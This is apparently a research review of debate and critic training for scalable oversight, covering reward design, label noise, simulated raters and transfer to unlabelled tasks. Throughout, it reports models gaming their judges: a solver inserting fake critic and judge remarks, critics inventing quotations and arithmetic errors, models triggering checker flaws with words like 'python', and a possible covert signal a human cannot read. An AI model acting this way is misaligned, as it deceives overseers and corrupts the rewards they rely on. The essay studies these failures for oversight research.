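Debate relies on the idea that a rater who can't find an error alone may still be able to check one that somebody else points out. In one common form, a solver model answers a question, a critic model responds to the answer, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. If r is the share of the judge's votes that accept the answer, the solver's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. Each gains what the other loses, and neither reward depends on the true answer.

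The argument for rewarding debaters this way is that a wrong answer is easier to attack than a right one. A wrong answer usually rests on a false step, so the critic only has to find that step and the judge only has to check it. To defeat a right answer, the critic has to invent a flaw, and the judge can catch this by checking the step the critic points to. As long as the critic persuades the judge more often with real errors than with invented ones, the solver does best by being right. Irving and colleagues make a version of this assumption when they claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the assumption holds, developers can train models on tasks that have no answer key, such as open-ended research.

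A critic rewarded for the judge's accuracy would receive a reward of r when the answer is right and 1 − r when it is wrong. Computing this reward requires a label for every training problem, but the critic is never rewarded for talking the judge out of a right answer.

### Debaters trained to win

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic published an update on training versions of its Claude 2 model to debate. Two copies argued for different answers to a question about a passage that the judge couldn't see, and neither copy saw the other's argument. Each copy received a higher reward the more the judge favoured its answer. The judge was trained on questions labelled with the correct answer, and learned to predict that answer from the arguments. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge trained without the arguments stayed at about 67%. Stronger debaters did not clearly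 make the judge more accurate.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debaters but kept the judge fixed. The debaters, based on the small Llama 3 8B model, read a short story and argued for opposing answers to a question about it. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on earlier human judgements, saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's final confidence in its answer. For comparison, the researchers trained an advocate with the same reward but no opponent, and assigned it the wrong answer half the time.

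Both kinds of training made the models more persuasive. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge sided with the lone advocate in 50% of cases, up from 36%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points in the debates but showed no clear change with the lone advocate.

The speeches suggest why. By the end of training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had at the start. The advocate apparently quoted less, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. What the debaters learned also worked much more reliably on a different judge, GPT-4o, than what the advocate learned. Having an opponent seems to have made empty assertions less effective, even though nobody rewarded the debaters for the judge's accuracy.

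Rebuttal contributed little to the judge's accuracy. Averaged over training, accuracy was 68% after the judge heard one advocate, 77% after a debate, and 75% after the judge read speeches from two advocates who had never seen each other's arguments. Most of debate's advantage over a single advocate therefore came from seeing the evidence for both sides. A judge who already has all the relevant text can't gain from quotations in the same way.

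### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

The August 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues tested that harder case. The judge saw the whole problem and the whole solution, but could still be wrong because it was weaker at mathematics. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained. On its own, it solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

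One model learned to be both the solver and the critic. The solver wrote a solution, the critic read it and wrote a critique, and the judge then voted on whether the final answer was right. Both roles could reason privately before writing. The researchers used the answer key only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

| What the solver's reward was based on | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
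|---|---|
| Judge's votes, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the answer key. The 2-point gain is modest and comes from four debate runs, three runs without a critic and one run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is too high because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

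The more important difference came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without labels can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method whose accuracy holds steady is much safer than one that must be stopped at the right moment. Some of this stability could come from slower training, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only about half of each batch to train the solver.

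Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary typed letter 8 before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always come next and answered 128. The correct count is 704, because letter 9 could arrive later or the secretary could have typed it already. The solver followed its mistake with made-up remarks from a critic who couldn't find flaws and a judge who found the logic clean. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

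### Keeping the critic from fooling the judge

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. In preliminary runs without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Accuracy then collapsed, according to Kenton and colleagues' own summary of the work. They solved this by penalizing critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits gave similar accuracy, but critics with the 150-word limit became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate.

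Some critiques within these limits were useful. In one case, the solver looked for the smallest value of an expression and assumed that a cubic equation had three positive roots. In a short paragraph, the critic pointed out that the equation had only one real root at the value the solver had chosen, which made that value impossible, and the judge rejected the answer. A subtler mistake might need more than 150 words to explain, and Kenton and colleagues regard this as a real drawback of the limits. They think that in training with debate, the players will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

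Instructions had little effect on how the critic ended up behaving, because the reward for winning overrode them. The default prompt told the critic to act as an honest broker, confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did, and when it had no better objection, it looked for ambiguities in the wording of the problem. A different prompt that told it to argue against every solution led to the same behaviour.

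The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Against this judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, often in bold or capital letters. Letting the solver reply nearly restored the accuracy that debate had reached with the normal judge, although the solver also resorted to capitals and accusations. A reply made no difference with the normal judge.

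Kenton and colleagues can accept a dishonest critic because they discard it after training and keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts are. That makes sense when the goal is a good solver, but the critic's dishonesty matters when the goal is critiques that help people judge, because the critic is then what people use.

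### Where the two payments agree and where they conflict

Before reading a critique, a judge may lean towards accepting or rejecting a solution, and the solution may be right or wrong. The critic's incentives in these four cases are as follows.

| Solution | Judge's first verdict | Payment for winning rewards | Payment for the judge's accuracy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accept | correcting the judge | correcting the judge |
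| Wrong | Reject | keeping the judge's verdict | keeping the judge's verdict |
| Right | Accept | misleading the judge | keeping the judge's verdict |
| Right | Reject | keeping the judge's mistake | correcting the judge |

Rewarding a critic for winning is the same as rewarding it for the judge's accuracy when the solution is wrong, but exactly the opposite when the solution is correct, because the critic then wins only if the judge errs. This conflict would do no harm if the judge never believed a false objection, because a critic could then gain nothing by attacking correct solutions. With a fallible judge, the harm grows as the solver improves, because more of the solutions are correct.

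Suppose a solver writes 100 solutions, 75 right and 25 wrong. One critic confirms right solutions and points out real errors. Another attacks everything. The judge might respond like this:

| | No critic | Critic that confirms right solutions | Critic that attacks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted, out of 75 | 70 | 73 | 40 |
| Wrong solutions accepted, out of 25 | 15 | 5 | 2 |
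| Solutions rejected (the critic's wins) | – | 22 | 58 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 93 | 63 |

When critics are rewarded for winning, the critic that attacks everything scores 58 and the other critic scores 22. When they are rewarded for the judge's accuracy, the critic that attacks everything scores 63 and the other scores 93. Compared with judging alone, a person would judge much worse with help from the critic that attacks everything and better with help from the other.

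The solver can still learn from the worse critic, which attacks everything. Without a critic, the judge accepts 93% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones, so being right raises the solver's expected reward by 33 percentage points. With this critic, the judge accepts 53% of right solutions and 8% of wrong ones, so being right raises the expected reward by 45 points, even though the judge makes nearly twice as many mistakes.

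Something similar happened when Kenton and colleagues told both roles to mislead the weakened judge. At first, the critic often missed blatant errors or accepted faulty mathematics. Later in training, it made up arithmetic errors, and the judge believed them. The solver learned to ignore its instruction to give wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as in ordinary debate. Debate can therefore train a good solver without producing accurate verdicts, and the solver's success is weak evidence that its critic would make a good assistant.

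Only the critic should switch to the accuracy payment, because a solver rewarded this way could profit from obviously wrong answers.

### A critic rewarded for the judge's correct verdict

Kenton and colleagues tried this payment in a separate experiment. They noticed that the critic in the main study stopped improving early, and wanted to know whether it could do better. They fixed the solver, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and trained only the critic. This time the reward used the answer key, in one of two ways:

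- In the version called B-judge, the critic stated whether the solution was right and earned a reward for being correct. This is an own-answer reward.
- In the version called B-convince, the critic earned a reward when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict after reading its message. This is a verdict-accuracy reward.

The B-judge critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including ones it had not trained on. The B-convince critic's reward rose only slowly. Kenton and colleagues published learning curves for both, but caution that the two rewards are not directly comparable. The B-judge reward is for the critic's own verdict and depends only on the critic, while the B-convince reward also depends on how the judge responds. A slower rise therefore doesn't by itself mean that the B-convince critic learned less.

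The result shows that a critic's ability to recognize a wrong solution is not enough to persuade a judge quickly. It is more direct evidence about this training method than the success of debate is, because the critic was rewarded in exactly this way. *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization* (Reedi) compares persuasion with truth as goals for debaters, but does so by evolving their prompts.

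Kenton and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have stuck too closely to its first assessment. They left both for future work and did not analyse the critiques in detail.

Noise would matter most if a good critique helped only a little. Suppose a better critique raises the chance of a correct vote from 50% to 55%. If the judge votes eight times on each critique, as in the main experiment, chance alone gives the average vote a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. The 5-point improvement would reach two standard errors only after about 100 critiques of each kind. An own-answer reward has no such noise, because it compares the critic's verdict with the answer key.

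A different problem arises if the judge works out its own answer and sticks to it, because all eight votes may then come out the same however good the critique is. A training algorithm that compares critiques of one solution then has no difference to learn from, and more votes won't help. The task may have encouraged the judge to work out its own answer, because it had to decide whether the solution's final answer was right. Solutions sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so even a judge that agrees a step is wrong may have to solve the problem again before rejecting the answer.

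The main experiment makes general stubbornness a less likely explanation. The critic without a word limit persuaded the judge to reject almost everything, so arguments could change its verdicts, at least toward rejection. But that critic could use the same style of attack on every problem. A critic rewarded for accuracy gains nothing overall from a style that makes the judge reject right and wrong solutions alike. It has to work out whether the judge should accept or reject each solution, then find an argument that is persuasive only in that direction. Kenton and colleagues suggest in their discussion that leading a judge to the truth is harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting blind spots.

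A critic rewarded for the judge's accuracy may also have less to gain than one rewarded for winning. In the example with 100 solutions, the judge alone makes 20 mistakes, so a critic can add at most 20 correct verdicts. A critic rewarded for winning starts with 15 rejections and could in principle add 85 more. If the judge in the experiment was already right about most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's solutions, the critic had few verdicts to correct.

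Another possibility is that the critic could tell a solution was wrong but couldn't show where, like Saunders and colleagues' model for criticizing summaries.

Some fairly simple measurements could separate these explanations:

| Measurement | Noisy judge | Stubborn judge | Critic can't show the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated votes on the same critique | often disagree | mostly agree | may do either |
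| Many more votes per critique in training | learning speeds up | little change | little change |
| An expert's explanation of the error | correct votes become more common | votes hardly move | correct votes become much more common |

Researchers should also break down the results by whether the solution was right and by the judge's first verdict. An overall reward curve doesn't show whether the critic corrects many false acceptances or mostly reassures a judge who was already right. Researchers could also test the effect of changing the judge's instructions. In ordinary debate, the prompt warned the judge that the critic had been told to find flaws even in correct solutions. If the judge received the same warning in this experiment, it had good reason to discount an honest critic.

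### When a judge benefits from a critic

Even an excellent critic wouldn't help a judge that won't change its verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, tested which judges benefit from a critic, without training any of the models. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In one condition, the judge saw only the solver's defense of its answer. In the other, a copy of the stronger model also acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer.

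The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones. If 75% of answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer has 75% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.43. The table also shows how often judges did their own checking when they reached a correct verdict, according to another model that reviewed the transcripts.

| Solver and critic / judge | Task | Macro-F1, no critic → critic | Own checking, no critic → critic |
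|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 0.69 → 0.83 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.77 → 0.91 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.62 → 0.77 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 0.78 → 0.79 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programs | 0.74 → 0.74 | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. In all three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, it had almost no advantage or none, so the judge had little or nothing to gain by listening to it.

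The benefit is smaller when the judge does better without a critic. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with a model as large as the critic cut the gain from 14 points to about 3, because the new judge was much better on its own. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt halved the gain to about 7 points for the same reason.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a successful case from the Qwen pairing. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, whose branch sizes added up to a requested total. The program was supposed to reject totals that were too small, but it set the minimum too low. Without the critic, the judge worked through the problem's examples and approved the program. The critic pointed out that a tree with three points has a total of at least 5. The judge then tried a total of 3, saw that the program accepted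 this impossible request, and rejected the program.

In a case from the gpt-oss pairing, a program gave the wrong result when its input was 0, and the critic identified that input. The judge drew up a table of checks and wrote that the program handled 0 as a special case. The code contained no such special case, but the judge accepted the program as correct with 99% confidence. A critic rewarded for the judge reaching the correct verdict would have received no reward for this correct objection, so training would not have reinforced similar ones.

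Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the answer and the first critique gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full exchange in 94–99% of cases. However, the models had not practised debating, and rebuttals could still be useful during training, as they were with Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge.

An updated account by Elasky and colleagues adds competition mathematics, which brings the total to five successes in eight combinations of models and tasks. With the larger Qwen pairing, the judge correctly identified 88% of the cases where the critic was right and 47% of those where the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which would account for part of the difference. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often accept the critic's verdict without verifying it, despite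 instructions to do so.

If a judge copies whatever the critic concludes, rewarding the critic for the judge's correct verdict is the same as rewarding it for its own correct verdict. The critic's verdict-accuracy reward could then rise quickly, as it did for Kenton and colleagues' B-judge critic, even if its explanations contained nothing the judge could check.

Critics rarely invented objections in these experiments when they were allowed to agree. They disagreed with a right answer in 1–2% of the logic cases and 3–11% of the programming cases. The programming prompt stated that critics would lose if they disagreed with an answer the judge found correct, but no training enforced this. Kenton and colleagues' critic also often conceded at first, but stopped after training rewarded it for winning.

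For future training, Elasky and colleagues propose a reward scheme that doesn't always favor attacking. When the solver and critic disagree, the judge decides which one gains and which one loses. When they agree, neither gains anything, and both lose if the answer is wrong. If gains and losses are equally large, a critic facing a right answer should attack it only if it has a better than even chance of fooling the judge. The critic then has no incentive to make attacks that will probably fail, but it still has an incentive to make convincing ones, which only a reward tied to the true answer would remove.

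## Where do the correct verdicts come from, and what do they cost?

Somebody has to know the correct answer to base a reward on it, and a developer who knows it could do without the rater. The developer could instead train a solver on the correct answers, or train a classifier to label solutions right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues raise this objection, and their results support it. Training on the correct answers produced a better solver than debate did, and their critic learned to classify solutions well but was slow to learn to convince the judge.

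The objection is right when labels cover every task that matters and nobody has to act on the model's explanations. The usual reply is that a developer can train the assistant on problems with known answers, then use it to help raters judge work without them. Kirchner and colleagues rely on this reply for their prover-verifier game. They think training on varied subjects could help legible writing carry over to fields without labels, but they didn't test this.

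The reply assumes that finding and explaining errors takes much the same skill in both kinds of task, and that raters can still use the explanations when the subject gets harder. It also assumes the assistant will be more useful on new tasks than a classifier trained on the same labels, though the classifier might carry over equally well. The argument for the assistant is that its critique gives the rater something to check, while a classifier gives only a verdict.

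### Five sources of labels

| Source | Cost | Common errors | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer keys and tests | Low once written | Keys omit valid answers; tests miss bugs or reject sound programs | High for mathematics and code, but few other tasks have them |
| Planted errors | Moderate | The original may already be faulty; the planted error may not matter | Limited, because planted errors differ from natural ones |
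| Expert annotation | High | Experts disagree or share blind spots | High |
| Raters with more time or information | Moderate to high | Mistakes that extra time doesn't reveal | High |
| Later outcomes | Low to record, but slow | Luck; no outcome for rejected options | Highest |

Even with a perfect answer key, the program that compares answers with the key can make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these errors. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are right, but the checkers reject 7–14% of right answers, for instance because they don't recognize 0.5 as 1/2. On general science questions, they reject 42–65% of right answers.

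Tests can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attack on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, that found a wrong solution that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled problems. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the same benchmark, chosen because models often failed those problems. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken. A critic that helped a rater approve a wrongly rejected program would lose its reward.

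Planting an error, as OpenAI's contractors did for CriticGPT, gives a known verdict on a task that has no tests. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) used this method for several of its five datasets, which cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Most of the flawed solutions come with an expert-checked record of what the error is or where it occurs, so researchers can test whether a rater rejected a solution for the right reason.

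*FindTheFlaws* (2025), the longer account of the work, shows how much labour this takes. GPT-4 inserted errors into expert-written solutions to mathematics and science problems, and the researchers checked each one by hand. They kept only 95 of the 187 problems with detailed solutions. In four of those 95, the corrupted solution still reached the right answer. For another 198 science questions, GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts revised 165 of them so that they might fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors are somewhat artificial and may differ from those of a model that is trying to deceive.

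*FindTheFlaws* takes its medical errors from GPT-4's answers to 319 exam questions. Two clinicians answered each question and reviewed GPT-4's answer, taking a median of 29 minutes per question. Individual clinicians agreed with the exam's answer key only 51–59% of the time. The researchers had chosen questions that GPT-4 found hard, and most of the clinicians had trained outside the United States, where the exam comes from, so some disagreements may reflect different medical practice. The researchers marked 97 questions as unreliable because neither clinician agreed with the key. Leaving out such questions makes the labels more trustworthy but also removes the kind of disputed case where raters may most need help.

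The clinicians could read GPT-4's argument while deciding, so their verdicts were not fully independent of it. Partway through, the researchers told them that GPT-4 did badly on these questions. After the warning, one clinician's agreement with GPT-4 fell from 69% to 58%, and their agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians showed no significant change. If an expert reads the assistant's message before writing the label, the assistant may be able to influence the label as well as the rater.

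Experts may also know less than the model. On the reliable medical questions, the best model scored 0.94 out of 1 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, while a single clinician scored 0.55. A single clinician's verdict would be a poor label for training that model, though a panel might do better.

A cheaper option is to let the rater judge quickly during training and to get the label from someone with more time or information. A slower check can find many errors. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked 600 examples from a popular dataset of questions paired with database queries. One researcher proposed corrections and another verified them, repeating until they agreed. They corrected 372 examples, or 62%.

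More raters don't always help. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. If the same 20% of tasks mislead all three, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. Irving (2025) argues in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that a debate protocol can overcome noise in human answers by asking often enough, but needs a separate defence against systematic error.

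### Asking for feedback after the outcome

Some verdicts become easy to reach once the outcome is known. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot has access to the features of three products, and the customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer asks questions, then buys a product or leaves.

In ordinary training, a language model playing the customer gave feedback straight after the conversation. In RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution. The researchers scored each decision separately. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 for a suitable television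 when the cheapest one cost $1,438 scored 0.77.

They then tested the trained chatbots with 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked both chatbots equally at first, but one had often led them to buy the wrong product. RLHS still rewards approval, but from someone who knows more. A verdict-accuracy reward could use the decision score directly. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator can make mistakes without encouraging the chatbot to mislead, as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said.

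Outcomes were easy to obtain here because the researchers had the full list of product features. Real outcomes may take years and depend partly on luck. They are also often missing for the option a person turned down. For example, participants who bought nothing received no further information.

### What a wrong label does to the reward

Suppose that a fraction e of the labels are wrong at random, and the rater is right with probability a. The rater's verdict matches the recorded label if both are right or both are wrong, so the expected reward is

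a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e).

If 10% of labels are wrong, an assistant that raises the rater's accuracy from 75% to 80% raises the average reward from 0.70 to 0.74. Better assistance still gets a higher reward, but the difference shrinks from 5 points to 4. If half the labels are wrong, every message gets the same average reward, and if more than half are wrong, wrong verdicts get the higher reward on average. More generally, if a checker wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects at different rates, the difference in reward is multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two rates (Gupta and Joshi).

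Random errors therefore mostly slow learning down. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without flips. The formula does not guarantee this result, since a Llama model collapsed with only 30% flipped.

Systematic labeling errors are worse than random ones because the assistant can learn the pattern. Suppose labelers check 100 programs and get 10 wrong. If the 10 are scattered at random, the assistant can't tell which they are, so its best policy is to lead the rater to the truth every time. But suppose the 10 are all programs that crash when given an empty list, which the labelers never tried. Then an assistant that always leads the rater to the truth earns 90 points, while one that persuades the rater to ignore this crash earns 100. Misleading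 the rater earns more reward in any recognizable group of tasks where more than half the labels are wrong, even if the overall error rate is low.

In a related case, Zhu and Kang trained a mathematics model on an answer key made of its own wrong answers. Its accuracy was 8–10% lower than that of a model trained on the correct answers. In the database task, using the original human labels instead of the corrected ones lowered accuracy by 5–12%. Neither experiment involved a rater, but both show that training on realistic wrong labels does lasting harm to a model's accuracy.

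In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built errors into the checker used to train a model on arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model started to write imitation code with invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the accepted word was "Certainly" instead, accuracy stopped improving too early but did not collapse, because the model could put that word in front of a sound solution. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict which outcome would occur.

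The model in that experiment could trigger the checker's errors through its own wording. A critic reviewing a finished program can't change a label that already exists, so it can only learn to predict the labelers' mistakes. But if the assistant writes the answer that the checker will label, it can also look for wording that triggers errors.

AI-generated labels need particular care because, as *Rate or Fate?* (2026) warns, they can contain systematic biases rather than random noise. Human review has a similar weakness. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training pressure concentrates a model's mistakes among the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Labels from the same reviewers would then be wrong most often on the mistakes that matter most.

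### The price of human verdicts

Even with perfect labels, measuring the rater's accuracy takes many verdicts. Suppose raters are right 75% of the time with one assistant and 80% with another. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of verdicts needed for each assistant is

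n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. A larger improvement, from 75% to 85%, needs only about 250 verdicts per assistant. Wrong labels increase the number needed. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, the researchers have to distinguish 70% from 74%, which takes about 1,970 verdicts per assistant.

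Comparing two assistants therefore takes about 2,180 verdicts. The working time depends on the task, as these typical times and time limits from the experiments show.

| Task | Time per verdict | Time for 2,180 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (Kirchner and colleagues) | 45 seconds | 27 hours |
| Shopping decision (Liang and colleagues) | 5 minutes | 182 hours |
| Short program (Wen and colleagues) | 10 minutes | 363 hours |
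| Medical exam question (*FindTheFlaws*) | 29 minutes | 1,054 hours |

The calculation treats every verdict as independent. Researchers need more if each person judges many items, or if many people judge the same few.

A study can afford this, but training needs far more verdicts. In one of Zhu and Kang's runs, the model went through 12,769 problems three times, writing 16 answers per problem each time, or about 613,000 answers in all. If each had needed a five-minute human verdict at the $1.10 that Liang and colleagues paid per participant, the run would have taken 51,000 hours of work and cost about $674,000. Training would also have had to pause after every batch of 1,024 answers while people judged them. Old verdicts become less useful as training proceeds, because they apply to messages the model no longer writes.

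### Simulated raters and their risks

Developers therefore use a model in place of the human rater during training. Kirchner and colleagues point out that this also lets researchers vary the size of the simulated rater to study how the gap in ability between rater and assistant affects the result.

Close agreement between simulated and real people before training is only weak evidence that the substitution is safe. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with people on 10 scenarios, each judged by 30 participants, and it preferred the same chatbot as the majority in all 10. With so few scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 69%. The test also used existing conversations, whereas training pushes the assistant toward new messages that score well. Shu and colleagues' predictor, for example, overrated the assistant trained against it.

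The simulated rater may also become less careful as training changes what it reads. In Kenton and colleagues' run without a critic, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge itself never changed.

Rewarding correct verdicts removes the incentive to make the simulated rater accept everything, but the assistant could still learn to communicate with it in ways people can't understand. Gupta and Joshi report that some model judges approve a response that is only a colon. A critic could learn to write a colon when a solution is right and something else when it is wrong. The simulated rater would reach the correct verdict every time and the critic would earn the full reward, but a person would learn nothing from its critiques.

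Only tests with people would reveal this. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. Developers could do the same for a simulated rater by collecting human verdicts on the same messages. About 1,090 human verdicts each time would be enough to detect a change of 5 percentage points in people's accuracy from 75%. That is roughly as many as two training steps would use if people judged every message.

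## Does assistance learned on tasks with known answers carry over to tasks without them?

Developers can train an assistant on tasks with known answers, but they mostly need its help on tasks without them. Whether the help carries over may depend on how different the new tasks are. An assistant trained on trivia questions might help people judge answers to other trivia questions, or to questions in a new subject, such as biology exams. The hardest case is a question whose answer nobody can check, such as whether a long research plan is sound.

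Researchers can test the trivia and biology cases by keeping some labelled questions out of training. They can't directly test the case where nobody can check the answer, because scoring a rater's verdict requires knowing the correct one. The closest substitute is to hide existing labels and use them only to score the results, as in sandwiching. But somebody has already answered every question in such a test, so researchers still have to extrapolate to questions that nobody has answered.

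### New questions of the same kind

Training can fail to help even on new questions of a familiar kind. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) took models that answer questions about images and trained them on their own answers, using preferences from a second model, the verifier. On MathVista, a set of visual math problems, one model's accuracy rose from 65.4% to 75.0% on the training questions and from 65.0% to 73.0% on new ones. On MMMU, which covers many college subjects, the same model and verifier raised accuracy by 3.8 points on the training questions but lowered it by 0.8 on new ones. Across six configurations, accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 points on training questions and fell by 1.4 on new ones.

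The difference between performance on training questions and on new ones is called the train-test gap. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, measured this gap for two goals that debaters can have: convincing the judge, and helping the judge be right. Their method, DebateQD, leaves the language model unchanged and improves only the prompts that tell it how to argue:

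1. The researchers wrote 35 short prompts in seven families, including logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. One logic prompt was "You use logical deduction to win debates", and one deception prompt was "You invent data".
2. Debaters using these prompts argued for opposing answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't see. Each argument could have at most 150 words.
3. The worse half of each family was dropped, and a language model wrote new prompts inspired by the survivors. One family of deliberately bad prompts kept its losers instead, as a check on the method.
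4. The process ran for 20 generations.

In the persuasion version, prompts competed individually and received Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A prompt rated R₁ should beat one rated R₂ with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)), so a lead of 400 points means a 91% chance of winning. Each prompt argued for both the right and the wrong answer, and spoke both first and second.

In the accuracy version, two prompts formed a team. They still argued for opposing answers, but they shared a rating that rose when the judge chose the correct answer. The rating formula treated the question as the team's opponent, with its own difficulty rating. The team's rating is a reward for verdict accuracy, although it is used to select prompts instead of to train a model.

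Reedi and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes for the debaters, judge and prompt writer. They took the 15 highest-rated prompts or teams from each run and compared the judge's accuracy on the training questions with its accuracy on an equal number of new ones. The table gives the gap in percentage points, first for the persuasion version and then for the accuracy version. A negative number means the judge did better on the new questions.

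| Training questions | 7B model | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.27 / 11.67 | 1.52 / 3.33 | −7.11 / 2.59 |
| 5 | −2.77 / 4.67 | −1.92 / 0.00 | −2.27 / −6.00 |
| 10 | −1.08 / 4.75 | 0.04 / 2.45 | −0.71 / 2.33 |
| 100 | −0.37 / 0.22 | −0.29 / −1.90 | −0.41 / 2.77 |

Persuasion had the smaller gap in 10 of the 12 cases, by as much as 13.94 points for the smallest model with three questions. The accuracy goal had the smaller gap in the other two, by 1.61 points for the 32B model with 100 questions and by 3.73 points for the 72B model with five questions.

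Reedi and colleagues conclude that pressure to persuade produces reasoning that transfers better. They argue that a persuader has to develop reasons, while a model rewarded for the truth can just state the right answer. But luck could produce much the same pattern. Suppose each of 20 teams leads the judge to the right answer 70% of the time. With three training questions, about seven teams would score 100% by chance. Those seven would be selected, then drop 30 points to 70% on new questions. With 100 training questions, the luckiest team would typically score about 79%.

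The persuasion version doesn't select prompts for the judge's accuracy on the training questions, so luck inflates that accuracy less. The gap should therefore be smaller even if its prompts are no better. The published confidence intervals don't settle the matter because they come from resampling the 15 top prompts or teams, which doesn't account for the luck of which three questions were in each set.

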